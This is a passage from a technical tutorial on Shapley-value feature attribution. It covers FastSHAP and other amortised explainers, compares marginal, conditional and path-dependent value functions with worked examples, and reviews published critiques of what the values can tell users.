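The normal approximation is much closer for all three players, even though three players are a hard test for it because, with one other player present, $t$ can take only two values. The approximation should improve when many inputs of similar size contribute to each sum, as in an image. But its errors can build up from layer to layer, and the attributions are not guaranteed to add up to the correct total. For an image with 784 pixels, $d^2$ is about 615,000, so the method is far slower than Deep SHAP unless it skips most of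 the coalition sizes.

### The 2017 test on handwritten digits

Lundberg and Lee compared how well LIME, two versions of DeepLIFT, and SHAP explain a digit-recognition network with two convolutional and two dense layers. They used each method to find the pixels that most distinguish an 8 from a 3, removed 20% of the pixels accordingly, and measured how far the network's log odds moved from 8 towards 3. Across 20 random images, estimates closer to Shapley values tended to produce larger changes.

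The SHAP values in this test came from Kernel SHAP with 50,000 samples, so the result is not evidence for Deep SHAP. The method most similar to Deep SHAP in the comparison is the newer version of DeepLIFT, which improved on the original. The DeepLIFT versions explained a normalised form of the last linear layer, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the model's final output, and this may account for some of the differences in the results. A large change in the log odds shows that a method found influential pixels, but not that its attributions are close to the exact values.

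Testing Deep SHAP's accuracy directly requires networks whose exact Shapley values are known. Boetius and colleagues used such networks to compare sampling methods on tabular data, with the average row as the baseline. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller problems. Witter and colleagues' tree-based estimator, TreeMSR, varied widely in accuracy from one dataset to another, which their tests on tree models had not shown. Comparing Deep SHAP with the same exact values could also show how large its errors are in trained networks, which can't be determined from small constructed examples.

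## Can a neural network be trained to output the values directly?

Kernel SHAP starts from scratch for every prediction, even if it has just explained a thousand similar ones. *Amortisation* avoids this repeated work by training a second neural network once. This network, the *explainer*, takes an input and returns all its attributions in one forward pass. As Chen and colleagues point out, the developer does the training in advance, and later users get fast explanations. In published tests on images, training an explainer saved computation overall after roughly 100 to 1,500 explanations. But the explainer isn't guaranteed to be accurate for any particular input.

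### One regression for all inputs

The obvious way to train an explainer is to show it many inputs with their exact Shapley values, but computing those values is the very cost we want to avoid. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train it without them, using the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted regression. Kernel SHAP solves this regression for the $d$ attributions of one input. FastSHAP instead looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve it for all inputs together, by minimising

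$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\hat\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a random training input, $v_x$ is its game, and $S$ is a random coalition drawn with the Shapley kernel's probabilities. For a loan model, a training step works as follows:

1. Draw an applicant and a coalition, such as income and debt.
2. Run the explainer on all the applicant's features to get their attributions.
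3. Compute the coalition's value and subtract $v(\emptyset)$. Compare the result with the sum of the attributions for income and debt.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the squared difference.

A single coalition reveals little about one applicant, but training covers thousands of similar applicants with different coalitions.

For any one input, the inner expectation is the same regression as in Kernel SHAP, so the attributions that minimise it while adding up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ are the Shapley values. A network that reaches this minimum for every input returns exact values, but this would require enough data, a sufficiently flexible network and perfect optimisation.

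Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, prove that the loss also limits the average error before training reaches the minimum. For squared errors, the algebra behind the regression gives an exact equation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}^* + \delta\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\bigl\|\hat\phi(x;\theta) - \phi(x)\bigr\|^2$$

$\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact values, and $\delta$ is the same constant as in the proof for Kernel SHAP. In the quiz game, where $\delta = 1/3$, the poor estimate of 5, 2 and −2 has a squared error of 8, so its loss is 8/3 higher than that of the exact shares. Lowering the loss therefore brings the attributions closer to the exact values, even though nobody has computed them.

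### Making the attributions add up

A network's outputs don't automatically have the right sum. FastSHAP can correct this by dividing the gap equally among the features:

$$\hat\phi_i \leftarrow \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\hat\phi_j\Bigr)$$

Suppose the explainer returns 4, 2 and 2 for the quiz game. These add up to 8 instead of 5, so we subtract 1 from each and get 3, 1 and 1. The squared distance from the exact shares falls from 5 to 2. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step never increases the distance, because it moves the estimate to the nearest point with the correct sum.

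The correction works best when it is also applied during training. On census data with 12 features, the average distance from the true values was 0.023 with the correction during both training and use, 0.041 with it only during use, and 0.050 without it. An alternative, a loss penalty on the gap, made the estimates slightly worse.

Without any constraint, the regression for the quiz game gives 3.8, 2.8 and 0.8, each too large by 0.8. In any game, the unconstrained solution is off by the same amount for every feature, because the kernel treats all features alike. The constraint therefore changes the sum of the shares but not their ranking. This may explain why Jethani and colleagues could leave it out of their image experiments, which tested only rankings.

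### A model for incomplete inputs

Training an explainer can take millions of coalition values, so averaging over 100 background rows for each would be slow. By default, FastSHAP gets each value from a single call to a *surrogate model*. The surrogate receives an input with a special mask value in place of the absent features, and it learns to predict the original model's output for the complete input. It approximates the original model for all inputs, whereas the surrogate trees in RegressionMSR approximate the game for one prediction.

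Suppose the surrogate receives only income and debt. Applicants with the same income and debt can differ in their other features, so the original model can give them different outputs. The surrogate must output the same value for all of them, and the average of the original model's outputs minimizes its loss. A perfectly trained surrogate therefore returns $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, the conditional value function. In practice it only approximates this expectation, and training the explainer for longer cannot remove the surrogate's errors.

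FastSHAP also works with other value functions. Jethani and colleagues trained explainers for the conditional, marginal and single-baseline versions on bank marketing data with 17 features. In each case, sampling methods needed at least 200 model evaluations per prediction, and sometimes nearly 1,000, to match FastSHAP's accuracy.

### FastSHAP on tables and images

Jethani and colleagues measured how many evaluations sampling methods needed to match FastSHAP on three other tabular datasets, with 12, 60 and 96 features. They obtained the true values by running Kernel SHAP until it converged.

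| Method | Evaluations needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, paired | 200–500 |

The paper's claimed speedups of at least 600 times over Kernel SHAP and 200 times over the best sampling method are measured in model evaluations rather than seconds, and they exclude training. A user who can run a few thousand evaluations per prediction would get more accurate values from sampling.

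The image tests used CIFAR-10, with 60,000 small pictures, and Imagenette, with 13,394 photographs. The features were 196 patches, too many to compute the true values. Jethani and colleagues therefore removed patches in order of importance and measured how often a separate network, trained on incomplete images, still agreed with the original prediction. They also did the reverse, keeping only the most important patches. The table shows the average agreement:

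| Method | CIFAR-10, removing (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, keeping (higher is better) | Imagenette, removing | Imagenette, keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Kernel SHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Kernel SHAP, zero baseline | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

FastSHAP did best when important patches were removed, and Kernel SHAP with the surrogate did best when they were kept. But Kernel SHAP used the shap library's default of 2,440 coalitions, far too few for 196 patches. The result shows that FastSHAP can compete with a short run of Kernel SHAP, not that it improves on exact Shapley values.

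### When training pays off

If training takes time $C$, and explaining one input takes $k$ with Kernel SHAP and $e$ with the explainer, then training pays off after $C/(k-e)$ inputs. Jethani and colleagues' timings give the following totals, including training:

| Images to explain | CIFAR-10, Kernel SHAP | CIFAR-10, FastSHAP | Imagenette, Kernel SHAP | Imagenette, FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
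| 100 | 0.8 h | 11.6 h | 1.8 h | 2.4 h |
| 1,000 | 7.6 h | 11.6 h | 18 h | 2.4 h |
| 10,000 | 76 h | 11.6 h | 182 h | 2.4 h |

Including training, FastSHAP takes less total time than Kernel SHAP when explaining more than about 1,530 images from CIFAR-10 or 135 from Imagenette. These figures assume that Kernel SHAP uses a zero baseline, which needs no surrogate. If both methods use a surrogate, and FastSHAP's reported training time includes the time to train it, the thresholds are about 720 and 125.

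Deep SHAP explained 1,000 images in 5 to 6 minutes without any training. FastSHAP would have to explain about 130,000 CIFAR-10 images or 24,500 Imagenette images before its total time, including training, fell below Deep SHAP's, in each case more than the dataset contains. The reason to train an explainer instead of using Deep SHAP is therefore accuracy or a very fast response, not total computing time.

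### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines them through attention layers. Covert and colleagues remove a patch by blocking all attention to it, so the network calculates as if the patch weren't there. The predictions still became unreliable when many patches were missing, unless they first fine-tuned the classifier on incomplete images. They used the fine-tuned classifier as the surrogate.

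It also served as the starting point for the explainer, which has extra layers that return an attribution for every patch and class. Training took 19 hours for Imagenette and 60 hours for a larger set of X-rays on two graphics cards. Explaining an image then took about 10 milliseconds.

On 100 Imagenette images, Kernel SHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations per image to match the explainer's accuracy, or 40,000 with pairing. Paired Kernel SHAP ran at about 10,000 evaluations per minute, so it would take 4 minutes per image to match the explainer. Training the explainer took 19 hours, so it saves time overall after about 285 images, or 570 if we count the time on both cards.

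The attributions' correlation with the converged values was nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for other classes. Converged Kernel SHAP was still better at finding important patches. Removing patches in its order reduced the average probability of the correct class to 0.59, compared with 0.69 for the explainer's order. But paired Kernel SHAP took 30 minutes to 2 hours per image to converge.

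*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes a chapter on an explainer for text classifiers built on large pretrained language models. The explainer predicts each input feature's Shapley value without further calls to the classifier, and the chapter reports a significant speedup with stable results. This evidence does not cover models that generate text.

### Training on noisy estimates

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, use a simpler training method. They run a cheap sampling estimator once for each training image and train the explainer to predict the results, even though these are very inaccurate. Suppose income has a true attribution of 3 for many similar applicants, while the estimates vary randomly between 1 and 5. The network cannot predict the random errors, so its best answer is the average, 3. If the estimates $\tilde\phi$ are unbiased, then

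$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi(x;\theta) - \tilde\phi(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi(x;\theta) - \phi(x)\|^2 + \text{variance of the estimates}$$

Variance in the estimates slows training but doesn't change which parameters are best. Bias does change the best parameters, because the network learns the average of the estimates, even if that average is wrong. In the experiments, training worked well with estimates from Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling but poorly with those from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias.

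FastSHAP's loss is also a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance from the exact values, so the two methods have the same target and differ only in the noise during training. Covert and colleagues found them about equally accurate for the same amount of computation.

In the Imagenette experiments, the explainer's attributions were much more accurate than the estimates used to train it, even when those estimates came from only 512 coalitions. The explainer also had lower error than Kernel SHAP when both used the same total computation, for every dataset size tested from 250 to 10,000 images. In this comparison, Kernel SHAP used 2,440 coalitions per image, while the explainer's training estimates used 2,257, which left the rest of the computation for training.

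Training can be worthwhile this early because the images used for training are also the ones to explain, so their estimates are useful anyway. Someone who has already run Kernel SHAP on a few hundred images may be able to improve the results with little extra computation. However, very noisy estimates can make training ineffective, and it is hard to know in advance how many coalitions are enough. The evidence for all three explainers also comes from overlapping groups of researchers, since Ian Covert and Su-In Lee worked on all three.

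### Predictions made from attributions

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a model that does not need a separate explainer. It calculates one number per feature and adds them to make its prediction. To predict a probability, it then converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

To make these numbers Shapley values, training minimises the prediction error plus $\beta$ times FastSHAP's loss. The game in that loss is ViaSHAP's own output for incomplete inputs. If we hold the predictions fixed, only the split among the features can change, and the Shapley values are the split with the smallest loss. A flexible enough model therefore gives exact attributions for its own predictions when training reaches the optimum.

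$\beta$ can also change the predictions. Even exact attributions leave a loss of $\mathcal{L}^*$, because a sum of individual effects cannot match interactions. A large $\beta$ therefore favours models with weaker interactions, which may be less accurate if the data contain strong interactions.

Alkhatib and colleagues tested ViaSHAP on 25 tabular datasets. The version built with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, predicted about as well as leading methods. Its attributions were significantly more accurate than FastSHAP's on both tabular and image data. But ViaSHAP has to replace the original model, so it cannot explain one already in use. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also relies on a particular type of model, an additive one, to obtain Shapley values instantly.

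### Checking and correcting an explainer

A few inputs can have large errors even when the average error is low. If one input in 100 has a squared error 100 times as large as the others, the average only about doubles. The equation for the loss also holds for each input separately, but $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown, so a poor fit may come from wrong attributions or from interactions in the model. Developers can estimate how often large errors occur by running Kernel SHAP to convergence on a random sample of inputs, but this doesn't guarantee that the explanation of any other input is accurate.

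Unfamiliar inputs are a particular risk because the explainer has to extrapolate, for example when an applicant earns ten times as much as anyone in the training data. Kernel SHAP still runs the model on this applicant's own values, although a surrogate would have to extrapolate too. The experiments above don't measure this risk because their test data came from the same datasets as the training data. FastSHAP outperformed most other methods even when trained on a quarter of the Imagenette data, which shows that it can learn from fewer examples but doesn't show whether it can handle unusual ones.

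An explainer also becomes outdated when the model changes. A bank that retrains its model every month would have to retrain the explainer too. Starting from the old explainer might save time, as starting from an existing network helped with vision transformers. If the bank forgets to retrain the explainer, correcting the sum can hide the problem, because the attributions will add up to the new model's prediction while still describing the old model. Monitoring the gap between the sum and the prediction before the correction is therefore useful, since a sudden increase suggests that the explainer no longer fits the model.

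Correcting the sum takes one extra evaluation per input, for $v(N)$, because $v(\emptyset)$ is the same for all inputs. With more evaluations, we could average the explainer's attributions with a new Kernel SHAP estimate. If their errors are independent, the explainer's attributions act like an estimate from coalitions we have already sampled. For a vision transformer explainer as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 40,000 evaluations, another 2,440 would reduce the squared error by only about 6%. For a tabular explainer as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 250, another 250 would halve it.

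These figures assume that the explainer is as accurate on this input as it is on average. If it is less accurate, the combined estimate gives it too much weight. A disagreement much larger than Kernel SHAP's confidence intervals is a sign of this, and it is then safer to discard the explainer's answer and continue sampling.

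## Do these methods explain the same quantity, and what can it tell a user?

Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP, Deep SHAP and trained explainers don't all explain the same quantity. Their value functions differ, so two methods can give different attributions for the same prediction even when neither makes an error.

### What each method estimates by default

| Method | Value function | Main source of error |
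|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Marginal | Sampling of coalitions |
| Tree SHAP with background data | Marginal | Rounding |
| Tree SHAP without background data | Path-dependent | Rounding |
| Deep SHAP | Marginal | The rule for passing credit through the network |
| FastSHAP | Conditional | The surrogate model and the trained explainer |

A user of the shap library can get different attributions for the same tree model depending on whether they supply background data.

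The table follows a classification by Chen and colleagues except for path-dependent Tree SHAP, which they list as a biased estimate of the conditional values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports that Lundberg described the algorithm differently in an email to them, saying that it assumes "the distribution generated by the tree".

The confusion goes back to the 2017 paper, in which Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but approximated them with marginal values. Some researchers have since tried to improve the approximation, while others argue that the marginal value function is the right one.

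### One prediction, four calculations

Suppose we have 100 rows of data with two features, A and B. Forty rows have both features equal to 1, 10 have only A equal to 1, 10 have only B equal to 1, and 40 have neither equal to 1. The features are dependent, since B is 1 in 50% of all rows but in 80% of the rows where A is 1. A model outputs a payment of 80 dollars if both features are 1 and 0 dollars otherwise, and we want to explain its output for a person whose features are both 1.

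| Value function | Neither present | A present | B present | Both present | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 32 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional | 32 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests A first | 32 | 64 | 40 | 80 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests B first | 32 | 40 | 64 | 80 | 12 | 36 |

When only A is present, the marginal calculation gives B a 50% chance of being 1, and the conditional calculation gives it 80%. The coalition values therefore differ, but the Shapley values agree because A and B are interchangeable in both games. Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions always give different Shapley values when features are dependent, but this example is a counterexample.

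The path-dependent values are less balanced. In the tree that tests A first, only people with A reach the test on B, and 80% of them pass it. The algorithm uses this 80% whenever it treats B's value as unknown, although only half of all people have B. In effect, it treats the features as independent, with 50% of people having A and 80% having B. Having B then looks less unusual, so B gets less credit than A. If the tree tests B first, A gets less credit than B.

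Both trees make the same prediction for every input, so they fit the data equally well. A small change in the training sample could determine which feature the tree tests first, and therefore which one appears three times as important. An ensemble with equal numbers of each tree would give A and B 24 each, but training doesn't guarantee that balance.

Marginal values can't change in this way, because they depend only on the model's outputs and the background data. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) derives a formula for a single tree's marginal values that combines the tree's output in each region of the input space with the probabilities of the regions.

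### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Suppose a different model, applied to the same 100 rows, returns A. Its output for the input (1, 1) is 1, and its average output is 0.5. With the marginal value function, A gets the whole difference of 0.5 and B gets 0. With the conditional value function, learning that B is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8. B therefore adds 0.3 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. A gets the other 0.35.

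*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a more extreme version of this example, in which A and B are always equal. The conditional values for the input (1, 1) are then 0.25 each, and would be the same for a model that returned B instead of A.

This is consistent with the rule that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. As Janzing and colleagues explain, the rule applies to the value function, here the conditional expectation, which B does change. But users usually care whether the rule holds for the model.

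Path-dependent values can also credit a feature that doesn't affect the prediction. A random forest considers only a random subset of features at each split, so one of its trees might test B first and then A on both branches. The tree's prediction always equals A, but its path-dependent attributions are 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B.

| Value function | Can an unused feature get credit? | What else affects the attributions? |
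|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | No | The choice of reference input |
| Marginal | No | The model's outputs for combinations that never occur |
| Conditional | Yes, if it is related to a feature the model uses | The method for estimating how features depend on one another |
| Path-dependent | Yes, if a tree tests it unnecessarily | The order of the tests in each tree |

### The case for realistic inputs

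The main objection to the marginal value function is that it evaluates the model on inputs that could not exist. One dataset for predicting mortgage defaults includes the minimum and maximum balance of each customer's checking account. If Kernel SHAP keeps a customer's maximum and takes the minimum from another row, the minimum can be higher than the maximum. No such account appears in the training data, so the model's output for it may be meaningless, but that output still affects the attributions.

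Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, therefore extend Kernel SHAP to estimate conditional values. They keep the regression and change only how absent features get their values, with four options:

- *Gaussian*: assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Their means and covariances then determine the distribution of the absent features given the present ones.
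- *Gaussian copula*: convert each feature to a normal scale according to its rank, sample as above, and convert the results back. This allows for skewed features.
- *Empirical*: take the absent values from training rows, giving more weight to rows that resemble the customer on the present features.
- *Combined*: use the empirical method when at most three features are present, and one of the other two when more are present.

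The empirical method gives each row the weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the customer on the present features. With a small $\sigma$, the estimate relies on only the closest rows and is noisy. A very large $\sigma$ weights all rows equally, as in the original Kernel SHAP. The combined method exists because few rows resemble a customer on many features at once.

Aas and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where they could calculate the true conditional values. One test used ten skewed features and an XGBoost model:

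| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Original Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The combined method reduced the error to about a sixth. In a simpler test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the new methods beat the original once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. With ten features, Tree SHAP did no better than Kernel SHAP, even though its developers had said it accounts for some of the dependence.

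These results show that the new methods estimate conditional values well, but they don't show that conditional values are the right target. The original Kernel SHAP estimates marginal values, so it would have an "error" in this test even if it estimated them perfectly.

The choice also matters for real data. Aas and colleagues explained an XGBoost model trained on the 28 features of the mortgage data. For one customer, the attribution for the variability of the credit account balance had opposite signs under the original and the combined method. No true values exist for such data, so they compared the generated inputs and showed that the combined method's inputs were more like the training data when the features were strongly related.

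### The case for changing inputs freely

Janzing and colleagues start from the fact that an attribution explains a piece of software. The software's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the features in the outside world. They therefore distinguish a person's real income from the number in the model's income field. Changing the number doesn't change the person's job or debts, so the other fields keep their usual distribution. The expected output after setting the fields in $S$ is

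$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here $do$, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the values instead of observing them. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. On this view, the marginal calculation is not an approximation, and replacing it with conditional expectations makes Kernel SHAP worse. Janzing and colleagues cite an early version of Aas and colleagues' work as an example of this mistake. They also note that the shap library had already switched its tree explainer to marginal expectations.

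The argument is convincing for someone who wants to know which inputs the software uses. But if A and B are always equal in real data, a model that returns A and a model that returns B make the same decision about every real person. Their marginal attributions for the input (1, 1) are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which differ only because the method evaluates the models on inputs that never occur. A developer could therefore hide a model's reliance on A by replacing A with B, without changing any real decision.

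Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to conditional values. Suppose no other row in the data shares any of a person's exact feature values. Once any feature is present, the only matching row is the person's own, so the first feature to join gets the entire difference between the prediction and the average. Each feature joins first equally often across all orders, so every feature gets the same average attribution, whatever the model does.

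In one example, a linear model fitted to data on 442 diabetes patients uses three of ten features. The conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the seven unused features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten attributions identical, including those for body mass index and sex. Averaging over similar rows avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

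Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline and prove a separate uniqueness theorem for it. One of their reasons is that averaging over data can give different credit to features that the model treats alike. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and a person has a 2 for both. If 90% of people have a 2 for the first feature and 50% for the second, averaging gives attributions of 0.1 and 0.5. Janzing and colleagues reply that the difference makes sense, because a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output.

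The user also has to choose a baseline. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that includes gender, with a baseline of zero for every feature. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the model makes the same predictions. The baseline is a man in the first case and a woman in the second, so the two attributions are based on different comparisons. Recoding the baseline along with the feature would remove the discrepancy, but the user would still have to choose which comparison to make.

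### Choosing between them

According to Aas and colleagues, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Hugh Chen et al., 2020) argues that neither value function is better in general and that the choice depends on the application. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they describe the function it computes, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they account for the relations among features.

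The later survey by Chen and colleagues gives examples. A developer debugging a model needs to know which inputs it uses, so marginal values are more helpful. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a protected characteristic through related features may prefer conditional values. In one mortality model that didn't use body mass index, conditional values still gave the index high importance because it was correlated with arm circumference, blood pressure and other features.

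Sundararajan and Najmi see the same behaviour as a danger for fairness audits, because an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses the protected feature. In the 100-row example with the model that returns A, B's conditional value of 0.15 shows that the output is related to B, but not whether the model uses B. Calculating both kinds of value would help, because a marginal value of zero for everyone, alongside nonzero conditional values, suggests that the output is related to the protected feature through other features.

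Chen and colleagues argue that having two kinds of Shapley value is not a weakness of the method. Correlated features cause similar trouble in linear regression, where different coefficients can fit the data equally well. Other versions of the Shapley value can use knowledge of how the features cause one another, but in most applications nobody has this knowledge.

As a compromise, *RelShap* by default fills in absent features from background data, as Kernel SHAP does, but excludes combinations that break known rules. In its example, age determines a person's life stage, and the model rejects a 35-year-old's loan application. Kernel SHAP evaluates impossible people who are 35 but in the "older" life stage, and gives life stage the largest attribution, 0.23. RelShap gives life stage exactly 0 and age the largest attribution. Both calculations used every coalition and every background row,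 so sampling error can't explain the difference.

A zero from RelShap doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. The model does use life stage, because life stage's marginal attribution is 0.23 and would be zero otherwise. RelShap also corrects only for strict rules, such as one life stage for each age, and not for looser relations, such as a tendency for people with higher incomes to have larger debts.

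### What an exact value can support

Even if the user has chosen a value function and computed the Shapley values exactly, each value is an average over many coalitions, whereas users often want to know what would happen if one feature changed. The two can be very different. In the sickness score example from the 2017 paper, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1 for a patient with both fever and cough, but curing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5.

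Suppose instead that the score gives one point for each symptom. The prediction is again 2, the reference output is 0 and both Shapley values are 1, but now curing the fever lowers the score to 1. A user therefore can't tell from the attributions whether curing the fever would raise or lower the score, but could find out with a single model call without the fever.

The user studies in the 2017 paper don't address this problem, because the participants already knew the rule behind a result and were only asked to divide the credit for it. They did not have to use the attributions to predict a new output or make a decision. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match those of people who understand the model, but people who need an explanation usually don't understand the model.

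Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values can mislead users about which features matter. They show that for some classifiers, irrelevant features get more credit than relevant ones. Here, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any value were dropped.

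A small loan model shows how relevance and credit can come apart. It lends the following amounts, in thousands of dollars:

| Customer | No other debts | Other debts |
|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | 10 |
| Existing | 40 | 0 |

Suppose all four kinds of customer are equally common, so the average loan is 15. A new customer with other debts gets 10. Being new guarantees this amount, so it is relevant and the debts are irrelevant. But being new has a Shapley value of 0, and the debts have a Shapley value of −5. Because the two features are independent, the marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same, so switching between them doesn't fix the problem.

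This is because Shapley values also count the order in which we learn about the debts first. In that order, the debts lower the expected loan from 15 to 5, and being new then raises it to 10. In the other order, being new lowers the expected loan from 15 to 10, and the debts change nothing. Averaged over the two orders, being new gets 0 and the debts get −5.

This example is consistent with Shapley values, which measure changes in the expected output, not which features guarantee the prediction. But the bank couldn't tell the customer that her debts cost her 5,000 dollars, since she would get the same loan without them. If she used the attributions to decide what to change, she would pick the wrong feature.

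Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist, but they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. According to *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), their approach enumerated every possible function, so it couldn't handle more than a few features. It therefore provides little evidence about trained models with dozens of inputs.

**Disagreement between methods.** Sarpong and Commey cite impossibility theorems for feature attribution, proved by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, as evidence that methods are bound to disagree. They also describe a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey respond with a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. A completed checklist would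 show why two explanations differ, but the user would still have to decide which assumptions suit the question.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that dividing a payout among players is a different problem from the ones users want explanations to solve. It advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. One such setting is a linear model with marginal values, where each attribution, $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, is exactly how much the output would fall if that feature moved to its average and the others stayed the same. When features interact, that change can differ from the attribution in size and sign.
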